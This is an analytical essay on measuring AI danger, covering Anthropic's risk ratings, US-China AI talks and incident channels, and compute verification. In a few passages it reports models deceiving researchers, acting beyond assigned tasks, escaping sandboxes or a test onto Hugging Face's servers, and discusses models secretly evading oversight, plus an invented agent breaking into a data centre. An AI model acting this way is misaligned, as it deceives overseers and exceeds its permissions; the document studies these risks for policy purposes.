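METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support a rating of "very low" for catastrophic risk from automated research. In November, after METR had been given much greater access to internal data, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold,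 finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

### The rating for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. The argument for that rating comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and is close to the formula for expected loss. The report divides misalignment into problems Anthropic knows about, unknown problems that affect a model's behaviour almost everywhere, and unknown problems that appear only in certain situations.

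*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how Anthropic writes the risk from each kind of misalignment as a product of three terms: roughly, the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it could cause, and the chance that nobody prevents that harm. Anthropic rates these terms in words instead of numbers. For known misalignment, it rates the first term high, because it has seen examples, and the other two low.

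Ratings such as "low" and "high" are difficult to multiply because readers can interpret them differently. Suppose one reader takes "low" to mean 1% and another takes it to mean 10%, and both treat "high" as near certainty and the harm term as a probability. If two of the terms are "low", the first reader gets a risk of about one in 10,000 and the second gets about one in 100.

A conclusion can be unlikely even when each step leading to it is likely. Anthropic argues that a model causing certain kinds of harm would probably try more than once, that some attempts would probably happen in monitored places, that staff would probably detect at least one, and that they would then probably stop the harm. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, all four together have a 66% chance. At 80% each, the chance falls to 41%. Anthropic may have good reasons for thinking each step very likely,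 but readers need numbers to check that the conclusion follows.

Much of the argument also depends on a claim about capability, that the models probably can't secretly evade oversight. If they could, seeing no sabotage would be weak evidence that none was happening.

The rating evidently reflects Anthropic's confidence in a long argument more than any single measured rate. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment from "very low" to "low", which it later attributed to greater uncertainty after reports of models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. In November, Mythos 5.2 kept the same rating as Mythos 5, even though it went outside the weakened sandbox less than a tenth as often. Keeping the rating may be reasonable, because the newer model more often suspected it was being tested and because most sandbox violations are far from catastrophes.

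Anthropic revised a rating for models it had already assessed after finding that safeguards against biological weapons had been missing from conversations with contractors, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but it changed February's rating from "very low" to "low", partly because one overlooked gap made others more likely. The correction was sensible, and no capability test could have prompted it, because the models' abilities had not changed.

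Outside reviewers can question such judgements, but they need access to do it well. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions. Mowshowitz writes that borderline ratings are "ultimately a function of vibes", but thinks they usually lead to good decisions. He tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low.

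### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI reached the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release it because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which drew on a Wall Street Journal report.

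Astra was supposed to be a major improvement at working without human help. It was cancelled because of what it did with that ability, so the decision was based on propensity and alignment, whereas the levels in the Preparedness Framework describe capability. Astra's capability scores alone would have given little reason to expect the cancellation.

The decision is evidence that a company can act on alignment tests without a danger metric, even at a commercial cost. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would apply the same threshold next time. Under pressure from competitors, a company could change a threshold described only in words, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

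### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

British nuclear regulators treat a plant as unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. Below one in a million, they consider the risk broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and no manufacturer can fly a new aircraft for that long to prove that it meets the limit. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts, which they know from testing and long service. If three independent control systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Accident records then show whether such calculations are roughly right across the industry.

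Nuclear engineers have fewer disasters to check their estimates against. If each of the world's roughly 400 power reactors had core damage once every 10,000 years, the American limit mentioned earlier, there would be one case about every 25 years. Regulators therefore rely heavily on data about pump failures, valve failures and human errors, and on models of how these combine.

AI developers have neither the parts list nor the long record. They also can't assume that safeguards fail independently, because three monitors built from the same model may all miss the same deception. Koessler and colleagues add that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about malicious groups and weaknesses in national defences.

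Even with good data, someone still has to decide what risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Many regulators seem to have simply copied their limits from elsewhere. The scope of a limit also matters, because risks under separate limits add up. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If an AI company accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe from each of the eight routes in Anthropic's misalignment report, and the routes were independent, it would be accepting a total chance of nearly 8%.

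### Are capability thresholds good enough?

Capability thresholds are practical because companies can already test for them. Test results are uncertain, but less so than estimates of how many terrorists will try to use a model. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a product is finished, that the danger is acceptable after all. A risk threshold gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the estimate depends on so many uncertain factors that the company could probably justify one.

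Capability thresholds can also rule out some dangers with little effort. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. The laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better than those without it illustrates the second claim. The first claim holds only if the testers drew out the model's best performance and thought of the right skill to test.

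Different capability thresholds can allow very different amounts of risk. A company might require strict safeguards for a biological skill that adds one expected death a year and lenient ones for a hacking skill that adds a hundred a year, without noticing the difference. Estimating both risks in the same units would reveal the inconsistency, even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten.

Capability thresholds worked best when most models were clearly below them. Anthropic already maintains the safeguards required at its first biological threshold, so another test showing its models are capable would add little. The company now has to judge whether those safeguards are strong enough, which depends on who attacks them, how often, and what happens when they fail.

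## Does the lack of a danger measure prevent rival states from agreeing on the threat?

The lack of a danger measure makes it harder for rival states to agree on the threat from AI, but it probably isn't the main obstacle. Without a shared metric, the United States and China still opened talks on AI in 2026 and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. They did not agree to slow down, seemingly more because of distrust and the American wish to stay ahead than because they lacked a danger measure.

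### The argument in four steps

The case for blaming the missing measure runs as follows:

1. Rival states will hold back only if they share a view of the danger.
2. They can share a view of the danger only if they have measures that both accept.
3. AI offers only capability metrics.
4. A government that sees a rival's high score treats it as a strength to match, not as a hazard to everyone.

If all four are true, each new benchmark record gives the other side a reason to speed up.

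Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that missiles and warheads have signatures a rival can detect, while working out everything an algorithm can do is much harder. With nuclear weapons, he adds, "you basically knew what you were dealing with". Sullivan is writing about verification, or checking that a rival keeps its word, so on this view even capability is hard for rivals to measure together.

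Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state-media commentary on what China and the United States should discuss, argues that the two countries must first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. If their definitions of "major risk" differ, it argues, they cannot coordinate on anything that depends on those definitions.

A July 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, denies that arms control suits AI at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty could count and cap. One model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would find no change in the inventory. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part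 of the paper containing this passage, with their editing.)

Dodge and Hochberg accept the argument about measurement, but they don't think better measures would produce an agreement. They believe that the United States and China want incompatible world orders and that China would cheat on any treaty, so they want the United States to deny China advanced chips and other inputs instead of negotiating.

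### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The talks under President Trump began as part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the exchange on AI the first such dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

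Four days later Xi Jinping met Trump at the White House. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi called for continued dialogue, joint efforts against misuse and human control of the technology, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026).

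The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The table compares the two sides' accounts of that agreement and of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
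|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Human control, as discussed in Shenzhen | Humans involved in any military decision | AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

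"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's announcement did not use it. Researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people, so a literal reader of the White House's statement might think the dialogue covers only systems that don't yet exist. The difference in wording is probably branding, but the governments have published no common definition of what their agreement covers.

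The United States and China have published no threshold for a reportable incident. As of 17 November, public statements didn't specify who would staff the warning channel, what would qualify for a warning or what either side should do after receiving one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical event for an attack.

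In July, an OpenAI model broke out of a test and got into Hugging Face's servers. Suppose an American model got into a Chinese company's servers the same way. Washington would call it an accident, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe that. The model's hacking score wouldn't help, because a high score is consistent with both an accident and an attack.

After Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He also said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These rules differ, because an air-defence system that fires at an incoming missile without waiting for a person would break the first but perhaps not the second.

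The official Chinese summary is less specific. In it, Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (Yang and Wang, 2026, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*). The commitment on military decisions therefore rests on Bessent's account. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

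Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the value of at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The date of the dialogue's next session remained unclear. When asked on 8 October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson referred the reporter to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. In a Caixin commentary on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri still described the session as set for that month. He considers the incident channel a good first step but notes that it works only after something has gone wrong. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

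### Talks without a shared view

Trump and Xi did not need to share a view of the danger to reach these agreements. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi was more measured, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). They still set up the channel, which a government has reason to want if it fears misreading the other's accident or having its own misread.

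Governments can agree on a phrase without agreeing on its meaning. At their May summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi both endorsed "strategic stability". Liu compares the two official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, concludes that the two sides meant different things, and calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity". The phrase "human control" may be ambiguous in the same useful way.

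But these agreements commit the two governments to very little. Neither has promised to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. The events of 2026 therefore show that rivals can agree on some things without a danger metric, though they may still need one before they will give up something valuable.

The Cold War is a better test of that narrower claim, and provides evidence against it. The United States and the Soviet Union never had a danger metric in the full sense, since nobody could calculate the probability of a nuclear war, but they still limited their missiles. Both knew roughly what a warhead would do to a city, so they had a common understanding of how severe the harm would be.

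There is no such common picture for AI. Sullivan describes a range of opinion, in which some people expect AI to take decades to spread, like an ordinary technology, and others expect a superintelligence explosion within a few years. This suggests a more defensible version of the argument, that rivals can agree on the threat without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, but will struggle to do so if they can't agree on how bad it could be.

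AI has some danger metrics as well as capability metrics, but none precise enough to settle an argument between governments that distrust each other. For instance, SaferAI's researchers have estimated the annual loss from one kind of ransomware attack, but only within a very wide range.

### Strength or hazard?

There is good evidence that governments treat a rival's capability as something to match. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies could rent in overseas data centres.

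Some Chinese commentators interpret American behaviour similarly. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators in the summer attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. They expected tighter American controls to follow.

Bessent's remark supports the argument but also poses a problem for it. He saw the Chinese models as a hazard and concluded that the United States should build stronger ones. A danger metric that showed exactly how much harm those models were doing might have made him more determined to stay ahead.

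Rival states can share a measure of danger only if they face the same danger, and the same AI system can endanger one country and protect another. This was also true of nuclear weapons. Analysts in both Washington and Moscow could estimate the yield of a new American missile in megatons, but the missile threatened Moscow and reassured Washington.

Some AI dangers, such as a terrorist with a biological weapon or a misaligned system that nobody controls, could harm both the United States and China, and Sullivan includes these two dangers among his reasons for talks. The two governments' discussions in 2026 largely fit this pattern of shared and opposed interests. They found common ground on misuse, incidents and human control, where both could lose, but not on chips, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng,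 2026) describes the chip and export-control disputes as unresolved despite the warmth between the leaders.

### Three inspections or seven

Rival states have failed to agree even when they could state their disagreement as a single small number. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

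*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach negotiators about AI, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from seismology.

The science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose instruments recorded 100 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 3% chance of finding it with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. If other intelligence narrowed the list to 20 tremors, the chances would rise to 15% and 35%. Both governments could accept these figures and still disagree about whether a 15% chance of exposure would deter cheating, or whether four extra visits were worth the risk of letting in spies.

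Opponents of a test ban also used technical doubt to argue against it. A country could muffle the signal from a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be to hide a test this way. Both sides made real technical claims, but those claims could not determine how much risk was acceptable.

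The negotiations for a complete ban failed, and the treaty that the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors. This partly supports the measurement argument, because the governments agreed where they could check compliance from a distance and failed where they couldn't. But checking compliance meant detecting whether a test had happened, which didn't require measuring how dangerous it was.

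Counting missiles didn't end disputes either, as the quarrel over the "window of vulnerability" showed. In an older example from Dodge and Hochberg, other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to enforce it.

### When both accept the number

Even if researchers produced a perfect danger metric and both governments accepted it, the governments might still race. A simple game with invented numbers shows how.

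Suppose two countries can each race to build stronger AI or hold back. Both agree that each country that races adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, in which each would lose 100 units. A country that races alone gains a lead worth 20 units, and its rival loses 20. If both race, neither gets a lead. The table shows the expected result for one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
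|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | −25 |
| Country races | +15 | −10 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 15 rather than 0, and if the rival races, it yields −10 rather than −25. So even though both states judge the danger correctly, if both race, each gets −10 instead of the 0 it would have had if both had held back.

With these payoffs, racing stops being worthwhile only if each racing country adds more than 20 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. A better measure would change the outcome if the governments believed the figure was 5 when it was really 30, but not if they were unsure whether it was 3 or 15. So the missing metric matters most when the plausible estimates lie on both sides of the point where a government would change course. Experts disagree so much about AI that their estimates may well lie on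 both sides, but nobody knows where that point is for Washington or Beijing.

The two countries could escape from the game with a treaty, since both prefer 0 to −10. To check that the other was complying, each would need to monitor chips, data centres and training runs. Dodge and Hochberg say that these do not lend themselves to inspections or ceilings. Daley disagrees, at least for now, because a large training run requires so many chips and so much power that it is reasonably visible. Negotiators could therefore use compute to check compliance even though it is a poor measure of danger, much as they once used launcher counts.

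A country that expects to win a race has no use for a treaty, even if it and its rival use the same danger metric. Suppose one of the two countries would gain the 20-unit lead even when both race. After subtracting 10 for the danger, it would expect +10 from a race, compared with 0 from a treaty. Its rival would expect −30 from a race and would badly want the treaty.

Daley raises this possibility in general terms. He thinks mutual warning is most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will last. If a large enough lead would last and prove decisive, the leader has no incentive to take part. Daley adds that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". The nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other, and AI may have no equivalent.

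### Secrets

Secrecy also makes measures hard to share. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Daley cites, argue that arms control is so rare because a state needs enough access to see whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses the state could exploit in a war.

This problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are large and easy to recognise from outside, with the fermenters in a biotechnology plant, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are big and use a lot of power, but one cluster may run commercial products, permitted research and military programmes. An inspector who checked the size of a training run might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis.

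Better monitoring can make an inspected country more reluctant to provide data, because the software that finds a forbidden training run can also extract more secrets from that data. The inspecting country is then less sure that its rival is complying, and asks for more access.

The problem would probably be worse for a danger metric than for a capability metric. A benchmark score reveals little about a country's defences, but an estimate of expected loss from cyberattacks requires figures for how often safeguards fail and how vulnerable the targets are. A government that shared those figures for its hospitals and power stations would show its rival which ones are easiest to attack.

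If rival states withhold information that friendly governments would pool to improve their estimates of danger, the lack of a common measure is partly a result of the rivalry. It would then be misleading to describe it as a technical gap that researchers could fill to bring the rivals together.

### Telling the two explanations apart

If measurement is the main obstacle to agreement, we would expect people in both countries who see the same evidence to move toward agreement, and their governments to follow. We would also expect people who are not rivals to disagree about as much as rivals do. If conflicting interests are the main obstacle, we would expect a government's position to depend on whether it is ahead, and to change when the lead changes hands, even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger. We would also expect governments to leave things vague that they could easily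 define.

People who are not rivals also disagree often. The nine experts on the ransomware scenario differed widely, and UK AISI and Anthropic could not agree on why newer models behaved better after the Mythos 5 incident. So AI has a measurement problem that would exist even if China and the United States were allies. But this doesn't show that the measurement problem prevents the two governments from agreeing on the threat.

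The best evidence for conflicting interests comes from American officials' public statements. At the time of the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not cite uncertainty about the danger. He had earlier dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity. That belief could be his real reason, in which case better evidence might change his mind, but he could also hold it because it suits his wish to stay ahead.

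China's position is harder to interpret. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should discuss rules and standards that could apply globally, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Dodge and Hochberg say China supports controls because it is behind, and a country that is behind gains when everyone else slows down. That would fit the interests explanation, but a government that was sincerely worried about the danger would also call for rules, and these motives can't be told apart while China remains behind. If China took the lead and still wanted limits, Dodge and Hochberg's explanation would look much weaker.

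The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is a clearer case. Hardly anyone thinks AI should decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and the principle requires no metric, yet Biden and Xi's governments took more than a year to agree on it. Sullivan attributes the delay to Chinese scepticism about American proposals to reduce risk, and to Russia's earlier opposition to similar language, which meant that an agreement would have exposed a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Politics can presumably cause similar delays when there is something to measure.

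Yuyuan Tantian's commentary treats the missing incident threshold as a problem of definition. Washington and Beijing could define a threshold in ordinary words, without a danger metric. California already requires AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, though neither state has such a metric. The missing threshold is therefore weaker evidence of a measurement problem than it first appears.

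The two countries may not have had time. A person on the Chinese side of the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that the September talks were very rushed and that the countries planned to take up specific issues in November. Or they may have agreed on a threshold privately. Their silence in the first two months is weak evidence for any explanation.

Bessent's plans for the dialogue are somewhat better evidence that measurement matters. He expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, which suggests that at least one government thought it had something to learn. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could get in the way.

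On the evidence so far, conflicting interests explain the refusal to limit chips or development better than the lack of a metric does. The case for measurement is stronger for incidents, because both countries could lose from a misunderstanding and have already said they want to avoid one. If they published a threshold for incidents but kept racing, that would support the view that a measure helps more with incidents than with limits. If testers from both countries ran the same tests and agreed that a model was dangerous, and their governments then accepted limits they had previously refused, that would show that the lack of a measure had mattered much more than it now appears to.

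## What could rival states assess together instead?

Rival states could exchange reports of AI incidents, declare large training runs, compare safety tests and review the science together. This would give them some shared evidence, though not a danger metric. Incident reports are the best place to start, because the United States and China have already agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, and a long enough record would show how often incidents occur.

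| | What it observes | Can a rival check it? | Secrets at risk | Does it help to estimate likelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Harm and near misses | Partly, if the effects cross a border | Failed defences, how much people use a system | Yes, for frequent incidents |
| Declared training runs | Large uses of computing power | Partly, from chips, power use and records | The pace of research, spare computing capacity | No |
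| Joint tests | A model's behaviour in agreed scenarios | Yes, if both sides can run the model | Test methods, weaknesses of closed models | Only within the scenarios |
| Scientific reviews | Mostly published research | Yes | Very few | They can record the range of expert opinion |

### Which incidents deserve a warning?

A warning channel needs a rule for when to use it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria after studying the rules for reporting disease outbreaks, cyberattacks, computer failures at financial firms and nuclear accidents. An assessor works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three verdicts. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should receive information or help, and "discard" means it needs no international response.

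In a hypothetical incident, a Chinese cloud company uses an AI agent to keep its customers' websites running. The agent breaks into a data centre in Oregon to get more servers. Staff notice after 40 minutes and shut the agent down at the first attempt. The break-in disables an American hospital's appointment system for a day and costs $2 million, but causes no injuries.

| Criterion | Answer for the invented incident |
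|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help to cause it? | Yes, according to the company's logs |
| 2. Do the rules exclude this kind of incident, such as a military one? | No |
| 3. Did a model assist with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control? | No, the shutdown worked |
| 4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? | None that anyone has reported |
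| 5. Did it cause a recognised kind of harm, and was the harm severe? | Yes, but it was not severe |
| 6. Does containing it require international coordination? | Yes, to find out what the agent changed in Oregon |
| 7. Did it do permanent damage with effects in other countries? | No |
| 8. Was it a near miss that revealed a flaw in other systems? | Yes, other customers use the same agent |

The verdict is an alert, but small changes to the story would alter it. If the agent had restarted itself after the shutdown, the developer would have lost control, and the third criterion would require escalation even without any damage. If the same flaw had caused a hundred such break-ins that month, assessors could add up the losses under the fourth criterion, for a total of $200 million. If the agent had been working for the Chinese navy and the two governments had excluded military systems, the second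 criterion would rule the incident out.

American investigators could examine the servers in Oregon but not the Chinese company's logs. Whether the shutdown worked the first time determines if the incident was an alert or an escalation, and the investigators would have to take the company's word for it. Gomez and colleagues see this as a general problem, because AI developers are usually the first to notice a danger and have the least incentive to report it.

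The researchers chose to leave intent out of the criteria. Assessors can rarely determine it in the first hours, and the World Health Organization's rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Omitting intent makes the criteria more useful to rivals, who could exchange a warning before they agreed on whether an incident was an accident. British and American analysts couldn't agree on the intent part of Singer's threat formula even though they were allies.

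Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases, most of them documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a cyber-espionage campaign that used AI, but less well for harm that builds up gradually. Two of the five escalated cases were a flood of sexual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users. On a numerical scale, neither reached the required severity in any single category of harm, and the researchers escalated both only after considering many small harms together. Two governments could easily disagree about such a case, especially if a company from one of their countries had caused it.

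One discarded case was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets, which fell under a military exclusion. Such an exclusion would be a serious gap for the United States and China, because military accidents are the ones a rival is most likely to mistake for an attack.

Washington and Beijing could take their definition of an incident from an existing law, but they would inherit its gaps. According to Gomez and colleagues, European and Californian rules mostly apply only after harm has occurred. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage, but a rival would want to hear about the theft immediately. Public health rules are stricter and require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

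### A channel that both sides will use

Hotlines have failed before. China did not answer American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. A separate line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice. These examples come from *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026), a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Elmgren and Koh wrote it after the May summit but before the two governments announced their own channel.

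One proposal is for a voluntary channel run by civilian agencies, because military contacts are especially likely to break down in a political crisis. Officials would exchange technical facts but not intelligence or accusations. They would also use the channel for routine business so that it still works in an emergency.

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a single event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The invented break-in in Oregon would probably not meet that definition, although it produces an alert under the eight criteria. A high threshold keeps minor reports from overwhelming the channel, but it also excludes near misses, which can reveal a flaw before it does serious damage. Officials could discuss near misses in their routine exchanges instead.

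The proposal also leaves out clearly hostile incidents that can be traced to a state. This exclusion loses little, because no government is likely to report its own attack. The difficult cases are those in which the victim can't tell whether the incident was an attack, and Elmgren and Koh's wording allows them to be included.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose making the warning procedure part of a standing dialogue in which officials from both countries would also agree on definitions, share information regularly and review incidents afterwards. They model the dialogue on an existing agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. In the invented incident, American investigators could use a review to ask for the Chinese company's logs, though the company might refuse.

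### From incidents to rates

A long list of incidents could eventually help estimate likelihood, at least for common kinds of harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track their losses from fraud and raise the alarm when the losses exceed a set tolerance. This method would also cover harms that have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. There is no single event to report, but a sudden rise in the percentage would be a warning.

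A count of near misses is hard to interpret without knowing how much people use the systems. Suppose American and Chinese companies report 20 near misses with AI agents in January and 60 in June. If the agents worked for 10 million hours in January and 30 million in June, the reported rate stayed at two per million hours. If the hours didn't change, the reported rate tripled, either because near misses became more common or because the companies got better at noticing them. Telling these cases apart would require companies to disclose figures that they might prefer to keep from competitors.

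Even from good records, the two countries could learn little about the chance of a first catastrophe, because neither country's list would contain one and minor failures might have quite different causes from a major one.

### Declared training runs as a warning

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain amount of compute before it started. Neither country would have to cancel its runs. AI companies and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint technical body would compare those records with what it knew about each country's chips, and could ask for access if something looked wrong.

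Daley presents compute as a warning indicator rather than a measure of capability. Declaring a large training run would be a bit like giving advance notice of a military exercise, which tells a neighbour that troops will be moving but not how well they fight. The notice would give a rival time to strengthen its defences or ask questions. But the rival would learn nothing about the likelihood of harm, because a careful developer and a reckless one would file the same declaration for the same run.

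A country could avoid declaring a training run by hiding a data centre or by splitting the work among several sites. The joint body would have to detect the hidden data centre, and it would have to recognise the split work as one run. If the limit were 10^26 operations, a run of 10^27 divided equally among 20 sites would use only 5 × 10^25 at each. A developer could also obey the rule and still reach the abilities it was supposed to give warning of, by using more efficient training methods or having an existing model reason for longer.

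The warning also has to arrive in time. Suppose an undeclared training run takes 120 days, monitors need 30 days to notice it, and the two governments need another 45 to settle a challenge. That leaves 45 days before training ends. If better methods cut the run to 60 days, the challenge would end 15 days after the model was finished, when the developer could already have copied it. Daley therefore wants monitoring during the run, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance.

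Monitoring data would also be useful to spies. Regular reports of chip use might show an analyst how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. Even a narrow report could help a rival predict the next model when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. A government also has to consider what the rival could learn by keeping the data and analysing it years later with better AI.

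Daley proposes a requirement he calls "filterability". Monitors should be able to confirm that a country is complying without learning anything else, and the country should be able to check what they collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the same methods would work for a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

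### Testing the same models

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the list of research priorities described earlier, identifies areas of mutual interest, meaning work that companies or countries gain from sharing even with competitors. Examples include risk thresholds, some verification methods and some tests for dangerous capabilities. The paper draws a comparison with aircraft makers such as Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information because a crash hurts them all. Similarly, a country that discovered that a new model could help criminals everywhere would have good reason to tell its rivals.

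They consider it more sensitive to share methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a model, since a rival could use these to make its own systems more dangerous. This distinction makes sense, but keeping the best methods secret gives the rival less reason to believe a reassuring result. To show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, a tester has to try hard to bring it out.

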